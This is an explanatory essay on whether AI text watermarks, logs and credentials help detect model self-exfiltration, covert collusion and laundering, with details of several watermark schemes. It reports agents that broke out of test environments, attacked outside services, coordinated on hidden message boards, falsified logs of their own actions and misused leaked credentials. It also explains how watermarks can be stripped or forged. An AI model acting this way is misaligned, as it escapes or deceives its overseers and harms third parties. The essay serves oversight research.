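# Whether marking and attributing AI-generated text helps detect model self-exfiltration and covert collusion

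## The threats, and the kinds of evidence about where a text came from

Provenance is evidence of which AI model, account or agent produced a text. The best-known form is the watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a text's word choices that anyone with the right secret key can detect. AI companies have begun to watermark their models' text, mostly so that people can tell it from human writing. A newer question is whether watermarks and other provenance evidence could also help catch AI systems that copy themselves out of their developer's control, coordinate in secret, or route their actions through other services.

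A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The trained model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. A computer uses the weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over a dozen words after "My favourite colour is". A separate program called the sampler then picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

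The weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model with any sampler they like. The sampler is a small piece of code on the computer of whoever is running the model, and watermarks are usually added there. A company that watermarks this way marks the text its own servers generate.

Most users have no direct access to a model's weights and instead send requests to a company's server, which returns text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on detecting weight theft through this channel, divides the set-up into an inference server, which runs the model, and a chat server. The company can log which account sent each request, when it was sent, and what the model wrote.

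An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and feeds the result back as text, and the model writes the next command. Nearly everything an agent does to the outside world therefore starts as text sampled from the model, which is why people thought evidence about authorship might help catch a misbehaving agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact either by direct messages or by changing an environment they share. Two agents with no chat channel can therefore still communicate if both can create files in the same place.

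### Self-exfiltration, covert collusion and laundering

Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. For example, an agent that helps maintain a company's servers could find the file containing its weights, send it to a machine rented under a false name, and start a second copy there. That copy would keep running even if the company shut down all its own servers.

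A human thief could produce the same result. The attacker in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* has taken over the inference server and works with someone outside to get the weights out, but need not be the model itself. The difference hardly matters for provenance, because a test that recognises a stolen copy should work whoever stole it. Model extraction differs from weight theft. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes it as building a working replica of a private model by sending it many queries. The attacker never copies the weights file, and the replica has different weights from the original.

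In covert collusion, AI agents secretly coordinate against their overseers' intentions. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) introduced "secret collusion" as a research topic, out of concern that agents would share information covertly in ways their deployers never intended. In an example from Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, two agents and a human user, Bob, post on a shared message board. An overseer reads every post and sees nothing odd, but the agents' posts contain hidden messages in which they agree on how to deceive Bob. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text is called steganography.

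Agents can also hide more crudely, by writing more or less openly where nobody looks. METR, which evaluates AI models, describes an example from security tests at OpenAI in July 2026 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files on it. The board consisted of folder names in an internal store of software packages. Whether this counts as covert collusion depends on how strictly one defines "covert". The coordination was plainly unsanctioned, and agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own work, but an engineer who opened the right folder could have seen the messages.

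Laundering means passing text or actions through another model or service so that the origin is lost. To launder text, an agent might draft a threatening letter on one company's model and have a second company's model rephrase it, so that the recipient gets the second model's wording. To launder actions, an agent works through someone else's machine. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes agents that sent requests through a public web-testing service and a website-screenshot service, and that used another customer's rented computer as a relay. The agents seem to have done this to gain access, since their test environment blocked them from making such requests directly. But a relay obscures the origin whatever the motive, because the request reaches the receiving service from the relay.

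### Breaking out is not escaping

News coverage in 2026 used "rogue AI" for very different events. Oliver Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to a system by technical means or trickery, as human cybercriminals do every day. Going by their names, the other three can be read as follows. An agent breaks out when it gets past the limits of its intended environment. It escapes fully when it runs somewhere its developer cannot reach, and self-exfiltration would be the obvious way to do this. Insider infiltration suggests a system that abuses access its own organisation gave it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) examines what the management of trusted human staff can teach about such "AI insiders".

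In October 2026, Sourbut thought that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, and that full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical but "perhaps nearby".

The OpenAI incident, his running example, shows why it matters to distinguish breaking out from escaping. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They left a small control program running on Hugging Face's servers, but the model that wrote the program's orders was still running at OpenAI. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the test, shut down the workloads and lock away the weights, and it reported doing so for the main family of models by July 23. A developer could not shut down an escaped copy this way.

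The year's other cases were also tests that reached further than planned. According to the security company Sophos, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in which its model Claude had compromised real systems at three organisations. Fortune (2026) reported on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents created fake profiles and attacked service providers. The term "break-out" overstates some of these cases. Simonnet, in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, a post on a security vendor's blog, counts one escape from a sealed environment and two cases in which someone had left internet access open.

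There are real cases of collusion and laundering, at least partial ones, so investigators have records to study. For self-exfiltration there is no escaped copy to examine, so any claim about how well provenance would work against it has to come from laboratory experiments and argument. The lack of a case to study is not reassuring. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the labs moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind what the systems can do.

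### Five kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence could connect a text or an action to its source. They differ most in whose help an investigator needs and where the evidence is found.

| Evidence | What it is | Who must cooperate | Where the evidence sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A hidden statistical pattern in word choices | Whoever runs the model, by adding the mark; whoever holds the key, by testing for it | In the text; the key stays with its holder |
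| Fingerprint | A trait of a model, planted or natural, that shows in its answers | The developer, if the trait is planted; whoever runs the suspect model, by answering test questions, knowingly or not | In the suspect model's behaviour |
| Writing style | Habits of vocabulary, phrasing and layout | Nobody, if samples from the candidate models are at hand | In the text |
| Provider logs | Records of requests, outputs and agents' actions | The company that runs the model, by keeping the logs and searching or sharing them | On the company's computers |
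| Signed identity credentials | A cryptographic proof of which agent, acting for whom, made a request | The issuer; the agent or its operator, by presenting the credential; the receiving service, by checking it | In the receiving service's records and the issuer's register |

Provider logs are by far the most detailed of these kinds of evidence. They can record which run wrote a paragraph, what instructions the agent had, what it did next and sometimes what reasoning it wrote down beforehand, while a watermark can show at best that a certain model wrote the paragraph. Anthropic found its three incidents by reading its own transcripts.

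Logs have weaknesses too, and METR's investigation ran into several. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and had to give much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified the record in places, making it look as though they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the falsification that METR saw was small in scale, but it shows that a log is reliable only to the extent that the agent is kept from tampering with the logging system. METR also depended on OpenAI to give its investigators access to the transcripts.

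The developer's logs cover only its own systems, so they don't record what an escaped copy does on a rented machine. An investigator then has the text the copy sends out, whatever records its new host keeps, and perhaps a chance to ask the copy questions. This is the best reason to care about watermarks, fingerprints and style, since they can travel with the text or the model, though they may not survive.

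Identity credentials would help a great deal if agents had their own. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most current deployments let agents reuse the credentials of a human or a service account. When several agents pass a job down a chain, it becomes difficult or impossible to tell which of them did what. In OpenAI's test environment, many workloads likewise shared a single credential for the package store. Stolen credentials are worse, because the access records would point to someone who had nothing to do with the activity. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for other agents to use.

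### Finding, attributing and reading

People who say that provenance "helps detect" misbehaving AI may mean any of three tasks, and a tool that is excellent at one can be useless for another. The first is finding suspicious text in a large stream of ordinary text. The second is attribution, which means naming the model, company, account or agent behind a given text. The third is reading, which means working out what a text secretly means.

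Finding an escaped model's text is hard mainly because there is so little of it among everything else. Every detector has a false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly reports as marked. Suppose an escaped model posts 100 messages on a forum that receives ten million in a month, and a watermark detector has a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The detector will wrongly flag about 10,000 unmarked posts, so even if it catches all 100 of the escaped model's messages, only about one flag in a hundred will be right. A better detector would make fewer of these errors, but it would still flag harmless posts that the company's ordinary customers wrote with the same model, because the watermark shows only where the text came from. If those make up 1% of the forum's posts, the detector will correctly flag another 100,000 posts as marked.

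Attribution starts from a much better position because something else has already made the text suspicious. Suppose the police test one extortion letter against the watermark keys of ten companies. At the same false positive rate, the chance of any false match is about 1%. Whether a match is useful then depends on how specific an answer they need. Naming the company may be enough to tell them whom to contact. In the OpenAI incident, it would have been little help to investigators inside the company, where about 1,200 agents ran on a handful of models. A watermark with one key per model gives the same result for every agent that uses the model, so telling the agents apart requires logs, credentials or a separate key for each agent.

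Investigators can misunderstand messages even when they have the whole conversation and know who wrote it. METR's investigators repeatedly saw the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name. That confusion was accidental, but steganography hides information deliberately. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* points to methods that hide information in a model's output in a way no statistical test could detect, even in principle. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) describes earlier work that can detect steganography, but only with the agent's own knowledge, which an outside monitor may not have. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn more broadly that coordination can be indistinguishable from harmless interaction even when overseers see every message. If they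 are right, overseers can fail both to find the relevant messages and to understand them.

Each threat calls for a different mix of these jobs. Investigators have to find an escaped copy on the internet and then match it to the model it came from. Laundering is an attack on attribution. When agents collude on a company's own servers, the company can often look up which of its agents wrote a message, and the harder part is noticing that the message matters and understanding it. On June 27, almost two weeks before the Hugging Face attack began, responders at OpenAI traced an alert about unusual network activity to a test whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The responders knew whose agents these were, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

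## How text watermarks work, and which models carry them

An investigator who has a suspicious text but none of the company's logs may still be able to have it tested for a watermark. The text watermarks that companies now use all work through the sampler, which picks each word from the model's options. Several words are usually acceptable, and the reader rarely cares which one the sampler picks. If it makes hundreds of these choices according to a secret rule, it leaves a pattern that anyone who knows the rule can find.

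### The green-list scheme

The easiest scheme to follow comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Companies have since chosen other methods, but the statistics of detection are much the same. The scheme has four steps:

1. The model calculates a raw score for every possible next token. Normally the computer would turn these scores straight into probabilities.
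2. The sampler combines a secret key with the token just before and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and the same preceding token always give the same split.
4. The sampler adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", and the model assigns equal probability to "grey" and "overcast". If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, a bonus of 2 raises the odds of "grey" over "overcast" from even to about seven to one. A different preceding word would produce different lists, and "overcast" might then be green, so the model doesn't always favor "grey".

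Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens outright. It is very easy to detect, but it makes the text worse because, for example, it bans "Obama" after "Barack" half the time. If green tokens get a bonus instead, a token with 99.9% of the probability keeps more than 99% of it even when it is red.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It needs the key, but it doesn't need the model or the prompt. People who write without the key hit green tokens only by chance, so the detector has to work out whether the count is too high to be chance. The usual measure is

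z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is how many more green tokens the text has than expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and 60% of the tokens in a text are green. If the text has 200 tokens, 120 are green, where chance would give 100. The typical fluctuation is about 7, so z ≈ 2.8. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 430 tries. If the text has only 50 tokens, 30 are green, where chance would give 25, and z is only 1.4. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 13 tries, which is too often to justify an accusation. The watermark is equally strong in both texts, but z grows with the square root of the length, so a text has to be four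 times as long to double the score.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of z = 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should pass. A text that is 60% green needs 400 tokens to reach it. When they had a small open model write 200-token passages with a bonus of 2, an average of about 160 tokens (80%) were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reciting something it had memorised.

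### Changing only the source of randomness

The green-list scheme changes the model's probabilities, so the text differs slightly from what the model would otherwise write. A second family of schemes avoids this by taking the random numbers the sampler needs from a secret key instead of an ordinary random number generator. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The game is just as random for the players, but someone who has a record of the moves and knows pi could work out where the rolls came from.

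The idea goes back to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who developed it at OpenAI in 2022. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* explains it with the simplest case, in which several tokens are equally likely under the model. The key and the last few tokens assign each candidate a number that looks random, and the sampler picks the candidate with the highest number. The choice looks like chance to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can look up the chosen tokens' numbers and see that they are suspiciously high.

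When the candidates aren't equally likely, the sampler has to preserve their probabilities. It can use the key to give each candidate a number u between 0 and 1, then pick the candidate with the largest value of u^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability. For example, suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The values are about 0.37 for "overcast" and 0.70 for "grey", so the sampler picks "grey". Over many positions with these probabilities, it still picks "overcast" 70% of the time.

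The detector then adds up −log(1 − u) for every token in the text. A token in unmarked text scores 1 on average. In marked text, a token with a probability of one half scores 1.5 on average, and one with a probability of one tenth scores about 2.9. A token that was nearly certain scores about 1, the same as in unmarked text, so the watermark is detectable only where the model had more than one plausible token to choose from.

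One drawback of a fixed key is that the same prompt can produce the same answer again and again, which users would notice. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, belongs to the same family but picks each token by a tournament. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the process. The sampler first draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, say "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy". The key and the preceding tokens determine a number for each candidate. Candidates are then compared in pairs, and the one with the higher number goes through to the next round until one is left. An odd word such as "nubilous" almost never wins because it is so rarely drawn as a candidate.

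The detector recalculates the numbers for the tokens in a text and checks whether their average is higher than expected for unmarked text. More rounds make the mark stronger. SynthID-Text also has a setting that strengthens the mark by changing the model's probabilities, but Anthropic says its own version changes only the source of the randomness.

OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, borrows from both families. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026), the key splits the vocabulary into blocks, much like green and red lists, and gives each block a score. The sampler favours high-scoring blocks without changing each word's overall probability. An "entropy budget" limits how much of the word choice the key can determine, and ordinary randomness determines the rest, so the same prompt can still get different answers.

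This makes the mark weaker. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, when the model has very little choice of next token, the basic form of textGrain is undetectable in some texts where Aaronson's scheme is still detectable. Very roughly, Aaronson's scheme is detectable in an unedited text of 10,000 tokens only if the model has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance at each step of choosing a token other than the most likely one. For textGrain, that chance must be more than 1 in 100. These are limits for very long texts and don't translate into detection rates for an ordinary email.

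### Short texts, facts and code

Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. Proofreading can also leave too little to detect, because when Claude corrects only the grammar of an essay, nearly all the words are still the writer's own. But a translation carries a full watermark, because Claude generates every word.

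OpenAI's own tests show that detection depends on length and subject even when nobody has edited the text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector therefore misses about one in five passages of roughly 150 words, even on a subject that suits it. OpenAI gave no percentage for mathematics in its text, but described detection there as "substantially lower".

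Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that watermark detection on code was close to chance. Aaronson, however, told a commenter on his 2026 blog post about Claude's watermark, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, that most code should leave plenty of room for a mark, since programmers can choose variable names and spacing and can solve the same small problem in several ways. These choices do exist, and a long enough program might contain enough of them to carry a detectable mark. But the test is better evidence of how well a detector works on the code that models actually write, at least for the settings tested.

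Agents act mostly through commands, scripts and short messages to tools, which are the kinds of text that carry the least watermark signal. A watermark should therefore be much easier to detect in an extortion letter or a long forum post than in the command that copied a file. This is an inference from tests on ordinary code, since none of these studies tried to detect watermarks in a misbehaving agent's output.

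*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that many detectors with an advertised false positive rate of 1% actually exceed it. One reason is that the advertised rate is often an average over all possible keys, while a company picks one key and uses it on everything. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a company that picked the tenth key would wrongly flag one human text in ten. In the paper's reimplementation of textGrain, the average rate stayed near 1%, but the rates for some keys were well above it.

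SynthID-Text has a different problem. The detector Google most likely uses sets its threshold using a sample of unmarked text, so the threshold is only right for similar text. When Dao and colleagues switched to Python code, every key they tried exceeded the advertised false-positive rate. A detector like this could therefore miss most marked code and still flag a good deal of unmarked code.

Dao and colleagues show that if a scheme's false positive rate is right on average, a much stricter threshold can give a reliable guarantee despite the risk of bad keys. To keep the total risk at 1%, a company could accept a 0.5% chance of having drawn a bad key and a 0.5% false positive rate with a good one. The detector would then flag a text only if a score that high would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 tries. In the green-list example with 60% green tokens, meeting that threshold takes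 about 410 tokens, compared with about 136 for the ordinary 1% test. The correction doesn't work for detectors that set their threshold from a sample, such as the one for SynthID-Text.

### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini models with SynthID-Text since 2024. It tested the method on nearly twenty million live responses before publishing it, and users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Few people noticed the deployment, partly because Google heavily restricted access to the detector, as Aaronson complains.

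Anthropic drew far more attention in August 2026 when it announced that every Claude model released after August 2 would carry a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. The law behind the change applies only in the EU, but Anthropic had no durable way to limit the watermark by region. Users can't turn the watermark off. According to Nemecek and colleagues, thousands of people objected online within days, and the business press reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions. Many feared that the watermark would make Claude's code worse. Nemecek and colleagues tested this on their two open models, and code correctness fell by three points on one and by too little to measure on the other.

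Anthropic then extended the mark to older models. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its table, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Supported models also carry the mark when customers use them through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six of the older models may not mark their text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control the output's randomness.

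The detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some companies that need to check their own Claude output. A positive result means that Claude probably processed the text, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Anthropic says the mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation.

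Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for that last point. Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the customer by which key matches, and that outsiders could not distinguish this from a single shared key by testing. They don't accuse Anthropic of doing this. As Anthropic describes its system, a match on a suspicious text identifies Claude as the source but does not identify the customer.

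Even confirming from outside that a model has a watermark is hard. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a published test that needs no key on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked. The first ten set-ups found nothing. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable that was missing from two sibling models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and unevenly, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov set in advance. By November 8, Anthropic listed both siblings as marked, and one of them now showed a pattern of the same size, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation. Reaching that conclusion took thousands of carefully designed questions per model, more than an investigator could expect to ask a suspect copy running on someone else's machine.

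OpenAI announced its textGrain watermark on October 5, 2026, with a narrower rollout. Rijo reports that eligible EU users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, were to get marked text over the following weeks. API customers in any country can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. OpenAI said it was not making watermarks a global default, so much of the text its models produce outside the EU is unmarked.

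OpenAI's detector is open only to researchers and expert organisations approved case by case. It reports whether it found an OpenAI watermark and doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI said that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for the comparison. This need not conflict with Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's result, which compares textGrain with Aaronson's scheme and matters most for text where the model has very little choice of words.

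### Why the companies started

OpenAI had a working prototype of Aaronson's watermark in 2022 but decided against using it. Aaronson attributes this mostly to fear that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a competitor that didn't mark its text. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the company also objected that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong accusations at scale, and that detection could most affect non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write. The fear of losing customers gives every company a reason to wait for the others to watermark first. Aaronson had hoped that California would solve this by requiring watermarks, but the state left text out of its rules.

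Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. According to Adobe Experience League, it applies as far as marking is technically feasible, and companies can use techniques other than watermarks, including signed metadata, logs and fingerprints.

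A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail on how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, the main technical measures are digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, which signatories add to their content. They may also keep fingerprints or logs of the output in a database. Text loses its metadata when someone copies and pastes it, so in practice identifying AI-generated text depends mostly on the watermark.

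The Code also commits signatories to give the public a free way to check whether content came from their systems. For text, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers this to everyone yet. Anthropic describes its limited preview as consistent with the Code, while OpenAI attributes the delay to missed watermarks and false positives. By February 2, 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, so that someone with a suspicious text can find out which company's detector to use without trying them all. This could be quite useful to an investigator, who would currently have to apply to each company separately.

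The stated aim of these marks is public transparency, and they were not designed with runaway AI in mind. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes helping people understand where content came from and how it was created or edited, and Anthropic gives compliance with the AI Act as its reason. Anthropic first disclosed its mark in a help-page update, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg took as a sign that the mark was a compliance measure and not a new feature.

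Aaronson had human misuse in mind too. In his 2022 lecture, he hoped watermarks would make it harder to plagiarise, flood blogs with propaganda, or imitate someone's writing to incriminate them. In the same lecture, he discussed an AI that spreads copies of itself across the internet so that nobody can turn it off. For that problem, he proposed that developers hide an off-switch in the model's weights during training.

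## Three views on whether provenance helps

Companies built their watermarks for public transparency, but some people think provenance would also help catch misbehaving AI. Others think such an AI would easily avoid leaving this kind of evidence. A third view is that developers should concentrate on what happens on their own servers. No one appears to have published a full argument for any of these positions that covers self-exfiltration, covert collusion and laundering, so each has to be pieced together from partial claims, many of them about resellers, students or official documents.

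### The case for provenance

1. Text often ends up far from the records of how an AI system produced it, and it may outlast them.
2. Victims and outside investigators can't read a company's logs, and the company may have its own reasons not to share them.
3. A watermark stays in the text when someone copies it, so anyone with the key can test the text later without the logs.
4. Some misbehaving agents will run on models that mark their text and will leave the mark in place, because they don't know about it or don't bother to remove it.
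5. A match tells investigators which company's model was involved. If every agent has its own key, a match also tells them which agent.
6. Several large companies already mark their text, so using the marks this way would cost little extra.

Therefore, watermarks will sometimes identify the source of a harmful text when nothing else would, and at a low price.

Most of the argument that provenance helps comes from research on multi-agent systems. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider a harmful answer that several agents wrote together and someone pasted into a report or an email, with nothing to show who wrote which part. They propose giving each agent its own key and keeping a register of which key belongs to which agent. An auditor with the register could find where one agent's writing stops and another's begins, then name the agent behind each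 passage. The auditor wouldn't need logs or weights, so the method could work even for agents from different companies.

Even where logs exist, the party holding them may have a reason to hide what they show. Gao and colleagues (2026), who developed an agent watermark called TRACE, consider customers who reach an agent through a reseller. The reseller may have swapped in a cheaper model, and it also stores the log that would prove this. AI developers can have a similar conflict of interest. In September, outside researchers reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that agents calling themselves OpenAI's had been posting on a small German wiki. The researchers believed OpenAI already knew. Mowshowitz (2026) responded in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that labs should not be the ones to decide whether to disclose such events.

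Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a victim can see what an agent does but not whose account is behind it. The company that runs the model has the account in its logs, but it can't tell which of its many sessions the victim is complaining about. Investigators can match the agent to the account by hand for a single incident, but Chocron and colleagues doubt that manual matching will keep up with the number of agents.

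The weak point is the assumption that a misbehaving agent would leave its mark in place. Nian and colleagues assume that agents cooperate, and they don't address deliberate removal or forgery.

The most direct argument about runaway agents is in a LessWrong comment on the post *Watermarking considered overrated?*. The commenter points out that a request to find security holes in software could be part of fixing it or part of building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A monitor that saw everything an account was doing could tell the difference, so someone running a harmful agent would split the work across several accounts. If the AI company watermarks its output, it can detect when text from one account is used as input to another and link the two. The company already holds the watermark key, so no outsider needs access. The commenter adds that the link would break if a weaker AI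 summarised the text in between and the watermark didn't survive.

### The case against

Gleichauf and Geer (2024) assess watermarks as a computer security defence in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, an article on the national security site Lawfare. They say a defence should begin with a threat model, an account of who the adversary is and what they can do, and they found no clear one for language models. US government plans at the time seemed to focus mostly on the risk that AI-written government messages would mislead citizens. A watermark good enough for that purpose could still be useless against an AI system that is trying to hide.

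Another rule is that a defence should not fail silently. Anyone checking a mark has to ask the party that can verify it, and Gleichauf and Geer ask what happens if that party is corrupt or an attacker has taken over its systems. They also note that a document stripped of its digital signature looks the same as one that was never signed, so removal can go unnoticed too. Similarly, a text that has lost its watermark in a rewrite looks the same as one that never had a watermark.

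They also worry that a leaked secret would discredit every mark made with it. They had in mind a secret method, but in the schemes companies now use, the method is public and only the key is secret. A company could therefore switch keys after a leak, but anyone with the old key could still forge texts that seemed to date from before the switch.

Their most important point here is that nobody can make unwilling parties mark their text. They were thinking of open models and hostile states and didn't discuss rogue AI, but a rogue model is an obvious example of an unwilling party. Extended to such models, the argument runs as follows:

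1. The sampler adds the watermark, and whoever runs a stolen copy can use a different sampler. An escaped model will therefore write without the mark.
2. A model that is still on its developer's servers can have another model rewrite its text, which removes the mark.
3. An AI system able to escape or collude in secret would probably think of this, so watermarks mostly catch systems that aren't hiding.
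4. Nearly all marked text is innocent, so a mark is no reason for suspicion, and a missing mark doesn't clear anyone.
5. Knowing who wrote a message doesn't reveal what the author intended or whether the message has a hidden meaning.
6. Anyone who can forge a mark can make an innocent company's model look responsible.

Therefore, watermarks will rarely help against the systems that matter most, and they may send investigators after the wrong party.

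Critics have argued for several of these premises in other settings. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, an essay about students and other human writers, makes the points about innocent text and missing marks. It adds that a cheat could use a second AI to remove the mark. Goedecke's *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026) argues the claim in its title. On forgery, MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reported that researchers could copy watermarks as well as remove them.

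Theorists disagree about how generally watermarks can be removed. *Watermarking in the Sand*, from the Kempner Institute, proves that, under assumptions it calls natural, no watermark can withstand every attack that preserves the text's quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm*, by Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, replies that two of those assumptions fail in practice.

*Is text watermarking a lost cause*, another LessWrong post, calculates how much text is needed to detect a watermark after editing, using a deliberately crude watermark as its example. Among words of several syllables that contain both an "a" and an "e", the first "e" comes before the first "a" about 43% of the time. A clever writer might raise this share to 75% without readers noticing. For a text to be a million times more probable as marked writing than as ordinary writing, it must contain about 65 such words if nobody has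 edited it, and about 190 if an editor has lowered the share from 75% to 65%. If editing lowers it to 55%, the test fails at any length, because the text looks more like ordinary writing than like marked writing.

Watermarks are less fragile than this suggests. A share of 55% is still well above 43%, so a test that counts the excess, like the z score for green lists, would detect it given enough text. With that test, a typical text would need about 385 of these words to reach a one-in-a-million false positive rate, about seven times the 54 or so needed before editing. A complete rewrite would bring the share back to 43%, and then no amount of text would be enough. Anthropic similarly says that light editing probably won't completely remove its own watermark, but replacing every word will.

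In the replies, a commenter who had once analysed audio watermarks called watermarking a "lost cause analytically" but expected it to remain useful socially and legally for some time. The commenter's reason was that people need different amounts of proof to win in court, send a threatening letter or enforce an internal rule. This helps the case for provenance, because an investigator who only wants to know whose logs to search could make do with weaker proof than a court.

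Another, more sceptical commenter expected companies to use such tools more for "detecting noncompliance with licensing terms" than for "detecting rogue behavior by agents". Companies have since adopted watermarks mainly because of EU law, so the commenter was wrong about why they would mark text, but may still be right that detecting rogue agents would not be the main use.

Watermarks could also make ordinary agents easier to hijack, a risk that this debate didn't consider. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reports that adding SynthID-Text changed how accurately models used tools and made them less likely to refuse malicious instructions planted in their input. The risk depends on whether these results hold for the versions that companies use.

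### The case for working at the source

Someone can accept most of these doubts and still think that developers have a good chance of catching a misbehaving model, provided they look for it before it leaves:

1. To copy itself out, a model must first do something on its developer's computers, such as reading the weights file or sending data. Agents that collude there leave traces there too.
2. On those computers, the developer can know which model is running, which account or agent sent each request, and what output to expect. It can check all this without the AI's cooperation.
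3. Good logs show what an agent did before and after it wrote a message, while a watermark shows at most who wrote the message.
4. A developer can shut down an agent on its own servers but not an escaped copy, so catching an escape early is worth far more than identifying the copy later.
5. Money and engineers' time are limited.

Therefore, developers should put output checks, reliable logs and monitoring of agents' actions ahead of better watermarks.

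The idea of checking outputs comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, but those answers would then differ from what the model would normally have written. Inference verification checks for such differences, so the thief must either leak the weights quickly and get caught, or leak them so slowly that they may be out of date by the time the copy is complete. The paper excludes a case that matters a great deal for self-exfiltration, in which the model itself gives away its weights as part of its intended behaviour, so its answers are exactly what it was supposed to write.

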